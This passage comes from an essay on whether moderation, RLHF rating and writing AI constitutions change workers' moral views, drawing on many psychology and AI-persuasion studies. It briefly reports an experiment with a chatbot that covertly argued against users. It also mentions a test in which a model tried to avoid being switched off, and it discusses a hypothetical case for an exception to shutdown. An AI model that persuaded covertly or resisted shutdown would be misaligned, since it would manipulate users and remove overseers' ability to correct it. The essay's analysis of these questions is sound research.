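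In the experiment by Munzert and colleagues, judging hateful posts made members of the public slightly less tolerant of offensive opinions. But participants who said they had already seen or received hate speech online were no more likely than others to want it punished. Judging such posts may affect people more than coming across them does, but people who see a lot of hate speech may also differ from others in many ways.

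### How distress and conviction could affect each other

Distress and a change in belief can occur separately. A moderator may have nightmares about a video of child abuse because the abuse still seems terrible, while a colleague who gradually comes to believe that immigrants are dangerous may sleep well. A questionnaire about symptoms would detect the nightmares but not the colleague's change in belief.

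Distress could still change what someone believes. People with PTSD are often constantly on guard, which may make hidden threats seem more plausible. Randy had PTSD and an anxiety disorder, and he searched his house with a gun every morning. That state may have made it easier for him to believe that several gunmen took part in the Las Vegas shooting. But he had reasons for fear besides the posts, since moderators who disliked his audits had threatened to beat him up in the car park. The belief may also have caused some of the fear, because a person who thinks killers are still at large has more to be afraid of.

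Coping with distress could affect moral judgment too. If people judge an act partly by how bad it makes them feel, as Effron proposed, then a moderator who suppresses those feelings all day may come to see the act as less wrong. Researchers have not tested this in moderators, and the effect would matter only if the suppression continued outside work.

Moral convictions can in turn cause distress. Psychologists use the term moral injury for the harm people suffer when they do, witness or fail to prevent something they believe is wrong. A moderator who has to leave up a call to sterilise autistic people could be at risk of it. The moderator might escape the discomfort by deciding that the rule is reasonable after all, as cognitive dissonance theory would predict, or by quitting. Spence and colleagues cite research in which volunteer moderators were more likely to leave if their values didn't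 match their community's.

If the moderators who quit are mostly those who object to the rules or can't switch off their feelings, the remaining team will be more numb and agree more with the rules, even if nobody in it has changed. A company that compared its new moderators with its experienced ones could easily mistake this difference for an effect of the work.

Cynicism is different from both distress and a changed moral view. A moderator who comes to think that child abuse is common has changed a factual belief, and may have good reason to, having seen evidence that most people never see. The moderator may also overestimate how common it is, because flagged posts aren't a representative sample of human behaviour. Either way, thinking that abuse is more common doesn't necessarily make someone condemn it less, and they may condemn it more.

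### Which changes have researchers shown?

In professional moderators, researchers have shown a change in factual belief, but none of the other three kinds of change that can explain a changed label. The change in belief was small, and they measured it within a single session.

| What changes | Shown in professional moderators | Only reported |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | No study here gave the same moderator the same post twice | Mistakes caused by outdated instructions |
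| Threshold for a label | No | Growing used to severe material |
| Factual belief | Yes, slightly, for repeated COVID-19 headlines | Lasting belief in conspiracy theories; a darker view of other people |
| Moral view | No | Colleagues who adopted far-right views |

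## Do raters' moral views change, or only their ratings?

Raters usually see less cruelty than content moderators do, but they spend more time choosing between answers and explaining their choices. Both activities can shift people's opinions in short experiments. But people's moral judgments also vary from week to week when nobody is trying to influence them, so a change in a rater's answers is weak evidence of a change in views unless we know how large that ordinary variation is.

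### How much moral judgments vary anyway

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured the variation with a task much like rating. In each session, people made 60 choices about which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient's profile listed eight facts, such as the number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, which spanned no more than two weeks.

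Every session included the same six pairs of patients, each shown twice. The researchers shuffled the facts and the patients' positions on the screen so that people would not recognise the pairs. They defined response stability as the share of times a person gave their more common answer to a repeated pair. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten has a response stability of 0.8. On average, people gave their less common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

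At the upper figure of 20%, participants were about halfway between perfect consistency and guessing. Someone who answered the same question ten times by tossing a coin would give their more common answer 6.2 times on average, so they would depart from it only 38% of the time.

A person may also change how they weigh the facts. To detect this, Keswani and colleagues used each session's 60 choices to fit a statistical model that predicts the person's decisions. They then applied the models from two sessions to the same 10,000 random pairs of patients and compared the predictions:

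model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, model stability is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6. A value of 1 means identical predictions, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Sixty choices are too few to estimate the weights of eight facts precisely, so even a person with fixed values would get a slightly different model each time. That error should not grow with the number of days between sessions, but agreement between a person's models fell as the gap lengthened. The correlation was weak (−0.12), though it suggests that some people's way of deciding had changed within days.

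Some participants came to rely on fewer facts. The researchers measured this with entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is each fact's share of the total weight. Entropy is 0 if one fact has all the weight and about 2.08 if all eight count equally. Entropy fell from session to session among the 196 people with the steadier answers. Another 153 people, whose answers and models were unstable, kept using many facts but kept changing how much each one counted.

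Keswani and colleagues point out that it's impossible to tell from the choices alone whether people simplified because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered most to them. Similarly, a rater who starts by weighing a joke's target, intention and humor might, after 500 jokes, check only whether it contains an insult. The labels would become more consistent, but it would be hard to know whether the rater had reached a considered view or was just taking a shortcut.

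In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. People answered on a scale from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not). About a week later, they judged the same dilemmas again with the characters renamed.

| After about a week | Result |
|---|---|
| Ratings that changed at all | 49% |
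| Average size of a change | 1.9 points |
| Ratings that crossed the midpoint | 14% |
| People who crossed the midpoint on at least one dilemma | 54% |

Few of these changes look like considered changes of mind. Among the 241 participants who returned for a third round, those who had changed a rating were more likely than others to change again. About 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and they accounted for only about a sixth of the changed ratings.

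The correlation between the first two rounds was 0.66, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Questionnaires about general moral principles have produced similar figures, from 0.46 to 0.82, even though the dilemmas here were far-fetched, which might have made people less steady than they would be on everyday questions.

If one rater in seven switches sides on a moral question, the job may not have caused the change. Random changes largely cancel out in a group's average, so the average is a better measure of the work's effect than the number of raters who switched.

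Not all inconsistency cancels out, though. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm reversed for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent annotators were also more lenient. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. Part of this gap could be a ceiling effect, since an annotator who scores almost everything 95 has little room to be inconsistent. If the rest is real, tiredness could make a rater's labels both less consistent and more lenient without changing the rater's moral views. That is a guess, because the study compared different annotators, not the same people when fresh and when tired.

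Some inconsistencies were extreme. In one exchange, a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. One annotator saw this exchange three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, but 0 to much the same request in different technical language.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which an annotator scored the same material at least 15 points apart. They judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. Only one case seemed to involve a real attitude that had not yet settled. These classifications depended partly on the researchers' reading of the material, but they are a reason not to treat a large swing in one person's scores as a moral change.

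### Pay and required explanations

Raters work for money and mostly don't choose what they judge, but their views may still change. In the 39-laboratory experiment on tuition fees, students whom the researchers told to write an essay changed their views as much as those who felt free to refuse. Psychologists once had good reason to think that working for money and without a choice would protect raters' views.

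Pay may matter more through what it rewards. *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that raised the hourly rate from $15 to $18 for a group that worked quickly and agreed well. Annotators who can earn more by agreeing have a reason to learn how their colleagues judge. They could agree just by predicting the usual answer, but if they also try to understand the reasons behind it, they might come to share them.

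Rewarding speed could instead reduce self-persuasion, which requires people to think of arguments, because someone who rushes has less time to do so. Many US data workers told the Communications Workers of America that their time limits were too short. They may have been making more mistakes but persuading themselves less.

Explanations should affect raters' views most when raters have to defend a single side. Preparing to debate an assigned side changed what debaters believed about the facts, but hardly changed which charity they gave money to. Similarly, a rater who keeps explaining why jokes about disabled men are acceptable may come to believe that few disabled people mind them well before believing that mocking disabled people is fine. But fairness judgments did change in the experiments on lawsuits, so raters' moral views may change too.

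Having to explain a label can also make a rater notice that they disagree with the guideline. Someone who clicks "acceptable" out of habit may try to write down why and find that the only reason they can give is that the guideline requires it.

### Guidelines the rater disagrees with

A rater who thinks a joke is cruel may still have to label it acceptable, as the Surge AI guidelines would have required in some cases. The rater could follow the rule and keep their own view, gradually come to agree with the rule, or bend it towards what they think is right. The first two responses produce the same labels.

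An experiment with a driving game helps to show how much raters' labels can change without a change in their moral views. RLHF software has to assume some rule by which people choose, and researchers normally look for the rule that best describes people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make people follow a rule that the researchers had picked.

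In the game, a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants compared two short stretches of driving. One rule favors the stretch that earned more points. Another favors the stretch with fewer poor decisions, given what the driver could have done. A vehicle that picks up a coin while heading away from its destination may do better under the first rule and worse under the second.

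The researchers tried three methods:

- Showing the figures: participants saw how each stretch scored under the chosen rule.
- Training: participants learned to apply the rule themselves.
- Changing the question: only the wording of the question was different.

The first two methods brought participants' choices close to whichever rule the researchers wanted. New wording did so only for some rules in some settings. The points for coins and destinations stayed the same throughout, so participants changed their answers without any change in what counted as valuable. Likewise, a company that retrains its raters and gets different labels learns very little about their values.

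In a follow-up experiment, participants learned a rule and then had to apply it in a new setting. For one of the rules, the training did not carry over, and the researchers think the procedure may have been too tiring. This is mildly reassuring, because a habit that can fail to carry over between two such tasks seems unlikely to change how someone judges their neighbours. But the tasks involved coins and destinations, which have no moral importance, and the experiment was not designed to test whether people come to believe in a rule they first thought was wrong.

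Raters can also depart from their own judgment without being told to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed their answers would train an AI sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it a norm. A rater who would tell a friend a rude joke may mark it as harmful because they think a chatbot shouldn't tell it to strangers. That rater's labels are stricter than their moral views from the start. If they later stop caring what the chatbot learns, their labels will become more lenient, and a developer could easily mistake this for a loss of moral concern.

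### Correction against reference answers

A rater who misses too many test items with known answers may lose the work, so most raters will learn to predict the company's answer. It is harder to establish whether they also come to agree with it.

Experiments in which people see an AI's answer after giving their own are a reasonable comparison. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces was more sad or more happy, first 150 times alone. In each of 300 further rounds, they gave an answer, saw the answer of an AI system with a built-in bias, and could then change their own. They did so in about 33% of the rounds in which the AI disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. Their own judgments also became more biased as a result.

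In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images of tissue with help from a supposed AI system that kept making the same kind of mistake. When they later did the task without help, they repeated the system's mistakes.

Both findings suggest that a rater's standard may stay close to the company's after the corrections end. Similarly, in the earlier experiments on coloured dots, feedback kept influencing people's answers in later rounds without it. But participants in all these tasks were trying to answer a factual question correctly, and they may have trusted the AI or the feedback to be right. On a moral question, a rater can accept that the company wants the label "acceptable" without agreeing that the act is acceptable. Raters who think ethical experts wrote the reference answers should therefore be more open to changing their views than raters who see the answers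 as company policy, though none of these experiments tested this.

The amount of explanation probably matters too. A correction that includes a reason, such as a note that disabled comedians often tell similar jokes, could change what the rater believes about such jokes outside work, whereas a bare "incorrect" gives the rater no argument to agree with.

### Calibration meetings

In a calibration meeting, annotators compare their labels and discuss the items they disagree on. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues describe such meetings in unusual detail. They hired annotators through a staffing agency, for about 17 hours a week over ten weeks, to read comments from news websites and mark qualities such as compassion, respect, alienation (language that treats a group as inferior or less human) and moral outrage.

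Each group had three 90-minute training sessions, where annotators labelled examples on their own and then discussed them. The researchers revised their definitions in response and made no further changes after training ended. Each group then met weekly with a researcher, who showed them how well they had agreed the previous week and went through difficult comments.

The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For moral outrage, these annotators reached 0.53, compared with 0.30 among online workers who had labelled similar comments without meetings. Across the five qualities that could be compared, their agreement was about 0.25 higher. The two groups also differed in recruitment and training, so the meetings may not explain the whole difference.

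In written feedback and exit interviews, several annotators said that hearing how colleagues approached the comments had helped them refine their own approach. These remarks were mostly about what the definitions meant. Two people with opposite politics could agree that a comment expresses outrage but disagree about whether the outrage is justified. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues did not measure the annotators' moral views before and after the project.

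Meetings still seem more likely than reference answers to affect those views, because people hear reasons from colleagues they know and have to reply to them. The direction of any change would depend on who attends. In this project, none of the annotators placed themselves at or to the right of the political centre, and one found it very difficult to remain unbiased about far-right politics. A group like that could strengthen the views its members already share. But the researchers also asked annotators to consider each comment from its author's point of view, which might have made them more sympathetic to people they disagreed with.

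The project also produced a pattern similar to the one Levari and colleagues found. When a batch contained more toxic comments, compassion and careful reasoning became rare. Annotators tried hard to find them anyway, and their agreement on these qualities fell. The disagreements addressed in a weekly meeting may therefore come from the mix of comments as much as from any real difference between annotators.

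### Persuasion by the answers

Raters read many AI answers, and some of those answers argue for a position. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that conversations with an AI moved opinion by 12.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.3 for human persuaders. These figures don't apply directly to raters, because the AI in those conversations was trying to persuade people and could answer their objections.

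Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday exposure. They assigned 3,160 people at random to one of three groups:

| Group | Effect on opinion | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Comparison group | Comparison group |
| Chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, for eight weeks | 1 percentage point | 0.034 |
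| Ordinary chatbot, then one openly persuasive conversation | 21 percentage points | 0.36 |

The covert arguments had almost no effect over eight weeks, while a single open conversation had an effect more than ten times as large. This is probably because people rarely bring up economic policy with a chatbot, so the covert version may have had few opportunities to persuade them. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that require people to have a persuasive conversation probably exaggerate the danger to ordinary users.

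Raters fall between participants in persuasion experiments and typical chatbot users. They can't change the subject, since the company decides what they read, and they have to read with some care. But most of the answers they rate aren't meant to change their minds, and they don't normally argue with the model. A rater assigned to political questions for a month would read far more arguments than the typical chatbot user, while one who rates recipes would read almost none.

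An answer can persuade someone even if it isn't meant to. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that only offered relevant facts and counterarguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points (d = 0.57), about as much as an AI instructed to persuade. An AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument did much worse. Ordinary informative answers can therefore change a rater's factual beliefs, often for the better. If a moral view depended on a false belief, it might then change too.

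People also seem to resist persuasion less when it comes from an AI. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their opinions more. Many thought an AI's position was fixed and saw no point in disputing it.

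Rating might restore some of that resistance, because raters are supposed to look for faults. A rater checking a claim about disability law is already questioning the answer to some extent, but one judging only its politeness may not question its claims at all. In the repetition experiments, people were more easily misled when they judged something other than truth.

Knowing that a text comes from an AI probably does little to protect readers from being persuaded by it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an AI label had only a small effect, but a card that revealed the chatbot's persuasive aim and exact instructions reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on each of 60 policy issues.

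The two answers a rater compares often come from the same model and differ mainly in tone or length. The rater then reads the same position twice and spends the effort deciding which version is better written. If the answers disagreed, comparing them could help the rater notice the weaknesses of each.

How long the effect lasts matters as much as its size. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that when participants were contacted again in September 2026, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and any effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. A rater who reads one persuasive answer will probably return almost to their old opinion before long. But raters on a long project may read a similar answer the next day, and neither this experiment nor the one by Velez and colleagues shows whether reading such answers often makes the change last.

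### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Some annotators write explanations or model answers, and may use an AI tool that suggests the next words. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) tested such tools in two experiments with 2,582 people in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes the procedure in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

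In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised tests in education. One group wrote alone. Another received AI suggestions of about 24 words that favoured the tests, and could accept each one by pressing a key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without suggestions.

People who wrote with the biased tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Reading a list of the arguments before writing had a weaker effect, so the information in them can't fully explain the shift. The tuition experiment left open whether using arguments in writing changes views more than reading them does, and this result helps answer that.

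In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who used the biased tool shifted towards its position, while those of the comparison group did not. The death penalty and voting rights are moral questions for many people, so this is some of the better evidence that writing can shift moral views and not just beliefs about facts. But a person can support the death penalty less because they now doubt that it deters crime, and the experiment did not separate such factual reasons from moral ones.

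Most participants thought the tool was balanced and denied that it had influenced them. Neither warning them beforehand nor telling them about the bias straight afterwards made a difference.

Even the roughly 30% of people in the first experiment who accepted no suggestions moved towards the tool's position. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on interviews with 19 people and records of 1,291 writing sessions. The interviewees wrote about whether social media is good for society, then watched a replay of their session and described what they had been thinking.

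Suggestions appeared whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, often before the writer had finished working out an idea. Writers then stopped looking for their own ideas and began deciding whether they agreed with the suggestion. Subjects that came up in the suggestions were more likely to appear in the essay, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had accepted directly. Writers still felt in full control because they could reject or edit anything.

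Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing, and rating tasks are designed to work in a similar way. The software shows a rater two answers to compare, and the rater seldom thinks first about what a good answer would be. If neither answer mentions that a joke about a disabled man might hurt his family, the rater may not think of it either. Asking raters to write down what matters in a good answer before they see the options might reduce this influence, but these experiments did not test that.

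The writing experiments measured only short-term effects, and the researchers had deliberately biased the writing tool. A less biased tool should change an annotator's views less each time, but the annotator may use it every working day.

### What months of rating might add

None of the studies in this section measured raters' own moral views before they started the job and again after months of doing it. The kidney experiment lasted up to two weeks. The annotators who attended weekly meetings worked for ten weeks, but the researchers studied their labels rather than their moral views. Velez and colleagues followed people's opinions for eight weeks, but those people were using a chatbot, not rating one.

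Researchers have shown that training and the wording of a question can change people's ratings while their goals stay the same, and that writing with a biased assistant can change opinions on contested issues, at least for a short time. The idea that months of rating change a person's moral views is an inference from such results, and it depends on small effects adding up. They might not, since the law students' bias was about as large after less than an hour as after five days, and most of the effect of a persuasive AI conversation faded.

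If rating does change moral views, it most likely changes them on questions that raters had hardly considered before, such as whether a chatbot should comfort a user who has behaved badly or say that the behavior was wrong. A company guideline may be the first developed position on that question that a rater has read, and the rater may then spend months explaining why it is right.

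## Do people who write rules for AI persuade themselves?

Raters mostly defend guidelines that somebody else wrote. People who write an AI constitution defend their own, at greater length and sometimes under their own names, for a company that depends on the result. If arguing for a position changes people's minds, it should affect these writers too. But writing a rule also forces a person to test it, so a writer whose view changes may have found a good reason to change it.

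### Who writes the rules

Anthropic published the current rules for its Claude models in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists two lead authors, three other people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Anthropic also consulted outside experts in fields such as law and psychology, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, put the constitution's length at about 20,000 words.

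Anthropic previously used a simple list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. Fortune (2026) reported that the new document explains the reasons for its rules because the company thinks a model that understands them will cope better with new situations. Askell and colleagues want the model to "ideally agree" with the reasoning. This makes the job more like writing a persuasive essay, since an author who hopes to convince an intelligent reader has to look for the best case, while a one-line principle can be written down without arguing for it.

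OpenAI released a first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024 (*Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024) and a major update nine months later that drew on outside feedback (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the drafting. Dozens of people have written parts of the text, anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final version. Much of the work is putting existing policies into simpler and more consistent words. Someone who contributes three paragraphs this way has probably committed themselves less than a long argument's lead author.

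Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026, after five to six months of work. The draft would require the company's models never to resist correction or shutdown (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). It is 37 pages long and is meant to guide models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is open to public consultation, so its writers will have to answer objections before they finish it.

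Members of the public have also drafted a constitution. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own, and the researchers turned the most widely supported ones into a constitution. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own list at the time. The participants' task was more like rating than writing, because they could agree with a statement in one click and never had to defend it.

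### An author's views before the job

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is one of the lead writers of Claude's constitution (and not the psychologist James Carlsmith, who ran the $1 and $20 experiment). In November 2025, before he joined Anthropic, he wrote publicly that working at an AI company might "distort your views directly", because his colleagues might form an echo chamber and his salary and shares would give him a financial interest in the company's success. He planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with the company and to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave. But he refused to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', since he might learn something.

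Carlsmith also reported that he had spent much of the previous year writing out what he considered the most promising plan for making very powerful AI safe, and that thinking it through in detail had made him more pessimistic. Simple self-persuasion would have made him more optimistic. But he wasn't working for an AI company at the time, and he was free to publish his doubts. An author whose employer has already chosen the plan may find it harder to reach that conclusion, or at least to publish it.

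The essay records an author's views before he started the job, and researchers lack such a record for nearly all annotators. But he is only one person, and unusually reflective. If his views change, the essay can't show whether the drafting, his colleagues or new evidence changed them.

Agreement among authors is weak evidence of self-persuasion, because a team could agree with every rule in its constitution from the first day. Carlsmith felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors partly because its attitudes were closer to his own. Other people presumably choose employers similarly, and companies choose people who seem to believe in the work. Selection doesn't produce complete agreement, though. Carlsmith also expected to disagree with many colleagues, for example by worrying more than most of them about AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended.

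People who write rules also have more choice than raters over what they write, but that may matter less than it seems. In the tuition experiment in 39 laboratories, free choice made no difference to how far the essay writers' views moved. Researchers have studied the other differences, a trusted audience and a public signature, separately.

### Saying is believing

In 1978 the psychologists Tory Higgins and William Rholes asked students to read a description of a man whose behaviour could be seen favourably or unfavourably. A man who seldom changes his mind, for instance, could be called persistent or stubborn. The students then described him to someone who, they were told, either liked or disliked him.

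In one experiment, students read a text about a man and adjusted their descriptions of him to suit a reader whose attitude toward him they knew. They later remembered the text as closer to what they had written, and their own opinion of the man had moved the same way. Psychologists call this effect "saying is believing". The distortion was greater after about two weeks than on the first day. Students who knew the reader's attitude but never wrote a description did not show this distortion, so hearing someone else's opinion was not enough to cause it.

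Later experiments by Gerald Echterhoff and colleagues found that adjusting a description to suit an audience doesn't always change the describer's own memory. German students who adjusted their description of a man for another German remembered him in line with that description, but those who adjusted it just as much for a Turkish reader did not. In 2008 the same group found that people who adjusted a description to earn money or to be entertaining also remembered accurately. The researchers conclude that the effect depends on trusting the audience as a guide to what is true.

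If that is right, an author who writes what the company wants purely for the salary should be fairly unlikely to persuade themselves. An author who respects their colleagues and wants to reach a shared understanding with them is more at risk, and a company that hires people for their values will employ many such authors. The tuition experiment suggests that the risk is wider, because even the instructed students changed their views. The two results are compatible, since the students had to invent arguments, while Echterhoff's participants only had to describe someone.

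These experiments were mostly small and used deliberately ambiguous descriptions of strangers. A rule about shutdown is ambiguous in some respects, such as who may order a shutdown, but its author can reread the arguments against it at any time, and colleagues may raise them. Authors also write for more than one audience. OpenAI's document is mainly for people, including outside critics, while Anthropic's is mainly for the model. An author who expects hostile readers can't adjust the text to please everyone.

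### Signing a judgment

Public commitment mainly makes people hold on to a view they have already expressed. In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard had students judge the lengths of lines after hearing other people give wrong answers. Students who had not committed to an answer beforehand went along with the wrong one about 25% of the time. Those who had first written down and signed their answers, expecting others to see them, did so about 6% of the time. Students who wrote their answers down privately conformed about as rarely, so signing may have added little to writing.

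Commitment helped the students in that experiment because their first answers were usually right. It would have been just as effective at making them keep a wrong answer. So publishing a rule may not make its author believe it more, but it may make them slower to give it up when someone raises a good objection.

Some evidence suggests that an audience can also change what people believe. In 1992 Dianne Tice had students present themselves as having a particular trait, such as emotional stability. Students who did this under their own name while someone watched later rated themselves closer to that description than students who did it anonymously. The study was about how people see themselves, and a person who has publicly defended human control of AI may similarly come to see themselves as believing in it.

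The best pooled figures concern behaviour. A 2017 meta-analysis of 141 papers by Tracy Epton and colleagues found that setting a goal changed people's behaviour, with an effect size of d = 0.34, and that the effect was larger when people set the goal in public. Keeping a promise to exercise differs greatly from believing a moral rule, so this figure isn't an estimate of how much people who write rules for AI persuade themselves.

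Companies can reduce the pressure on authors to stay consistent by making revision normal. Askell and colleagues describe their document as "a perpetual work in progress" and expect that parts of it will later look "perhaps even deeply wrong". Authors who have said this can change a rule without contradicting what they said. It is still easier for them to admit that some unspecified passage is wrong than to give up the passage that contains their best argument.

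### Testing a rule against cases

The case for drafting rules is that it can improve the author's thinking through a procedure philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a term John Rawls made famous in 1971. A person starts with general principles and judgments about particular cases, looks for conflicts between them, and revises whichever principle or judgment seems less secure, continuing until they all fit together.

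Testing AI rules on hard cases can lead the people who write them to revise their own moral views. OpenAI tests its principles on hard requests near the boundary of what a model should do, such as a request for a business plan for a tobacco company. Under the Model Spec, the model should write the plan without first demanding an ethical justification. A rule writer who began with the principle that a model should discourage harm has to decide whether that principle covers a legal product for adults. They can narrow the principle or decide that their first reaction to the request was wrong.

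This process can reduce disagreement without anyone giving in. OpenAI reports that its staff could often reach real consensus, especially once they had written down the trade-offs precisely enough to make the disagreement concrete. The company has an interest in presenting its process as harmonious, and it doesn't report how many people changed their views or whether junior staff mostly moved towards the views of senior staff.

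Experiments show that a single case can weaken people's belief in a moral principle. In 2015 Zachary Horne and colleagues gave people a dilemma in which nearly everyone rejects the option that saves the most lives. Afterwards, participants agreed less with the principle that one should always save the most lives, which most had strongly endorsed. The change lasted for several hours, even though nobody had argued with them or asked them to write an essay.

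Other experiments suggest that a good fit between principles and cases can also be an illusion. In 1999 Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon asked people to rate a set of arguments, then to decide a lawsuit involving those arguments. One argument was about whether a message posted on the internet is more like a newspaper article or a telephone call. As people settled on a verdict, their ratings of the arguments shifted to support it. Their beliefs ended up consistent because they had reinterpreted the evidence to fit their conclusion. An author who finds that all the considerations favour the company's rule should at least wonder whether the same has happened.

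### What happens when people deliberate

Deliberative polls give some idea of how careful discussion affects people's views when no employer is involved. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing papers, let them discuss the issues in moderated groups and question experts, and then survey them again. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend and surveyed a comparison group who stayed at home.

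Some views changed a lot. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from about two-thirds to about one-third, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond fell from about 60% to about 20%. Republicans and Democrats ended up closer together on most of the issues that had divided them. A year later, participants still voted differently from the comparison group, which the researchers attribute to greater interest in politics.

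These shifts are much larger than those in the tuition experiment. Participants had days rather than minutes, and they heard from people who disagreed with them. They also did not simply follow their group. Across 21 deliberative polls, Robert Luskin and colleagues found no regular tendency for groups to become more extreme or to move towards the views of their more privileged members.

The results are different when everybody starts on the same side. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil partnerships for same-sex couples. Groups from liberal Boulder, Colorado, became more liberal, and those from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. People's private answers afterwards also shifted, so politeness alone doesn't explain the change.

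A team at an AI company probably falls somewhere between the two. Its members may disagree strongly about particular rules, but they have all agreed to help build the product. Carlsmith listed groupthink as one concern about so many people who care about AI safety working for one company. Outside reviewers and public consultation bring in other views, although staff still decide which comments to accept. The team also has to produce a text and defend it, whereas people in a deliberative poll can remain undecided.

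### An author who doubts the shutdown rule

Suppose a new employee has to write the justification for a rule that a model must accept being shut down. She doubts the rule and rates her agreement with it at 40 out of 100. She thinks a model that was coordinating ambulances might correctly predict that shutting it down would lead to deaths.

She studies the usual argument, which Askell and colleagues also give. Training is imperfect, so a model may have harmful values without anyone knowing, and people need to be able to correct it before it does damage. The model's confidence doesn't justify an exception, because a model with bad values could be just as confident as one with good values. She writes this up, her colleagues comment on it, and the company publishes it under her name. A year later, she rates her agreement at 70.

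Several explanations would fit that number, but they make different predictions about what else should be true.

| Explanation | Her view a year later | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-persuasion | More favourable | She would have moved as far if nobody had read the text, and less if she had also written the case against |
| Saying is believing | Closer to her colleagues' view | She would have moved less if she had written for readers she didn't trust |
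| Public commitment | Hard to move after publication | A new objection affects her less than an equally convinced colleague who did not sign |
| Reflective equilibrium | Higher or lower, and probably about a different rule | She can name the case that changed her mind, and the rule changed too |
| Selection | Unchanged, or she has left | Authors who stayed already agreed when they were hired |

Although selection can't explain this author's move from 40 to 70, it could easily explain a survey in which 90% of authors support the rule. The doubters may never have applied, or may have resigned during the year. To rule this out, a company would need to ask people before they started and keep asking those who left.

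She may also have changed her mind because of something she saw at work, such as a test in which a model tried to avoid being switched off. In that case, colleagues who saw the same test but wrote nothing about shutdown would have changed their views about as much as she did. If she changed hers more, the writing probably contributed. Randomly assigning which author justifies which rule would be a better test, since authors may otherwise volunteer for the rules they already like.

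The rule's wording may help explain her rating. If she tested the rule honestly against the ambulance case, she might have added that the model should hand over its open calls before stopping, when the person in charge allows it. She might also have specified who can order a shutdown, so that the rule didn't protect someone who had stolen the system. In that case, her 70 applies to a better-defined rule, and she might still give the original a 40. The company should ask her about both versions.

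Self-persuasion looks more likely if the rule's wording hasn't changed since the writer arrived and she can now list eight reasons for it and none against. It wouldn't be certain, because the original rule may have been right and her doubts mistaken. It would help to ask her at the start to write down what would change her mind. She could then compare her later reasons with the ones she considered good before she had anything to defend.

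## When is a changed moral view corrupted, and when is it improved?

An author who comes to accept a shutdown rule after testing it on hard cases may have learned something. The same is true of a rater or moderator whose views change at work, so a changed view isn't a problem in itself. The worry that labelling corrupts people's values depends on a longer argument:

1. Developers collect labels because the labels reflect the annotators' values.
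2. The work changes those values.
3. The change comes from causes that are not reasons.
4. Therefore, the labels no longer reflect what the developers wanted.

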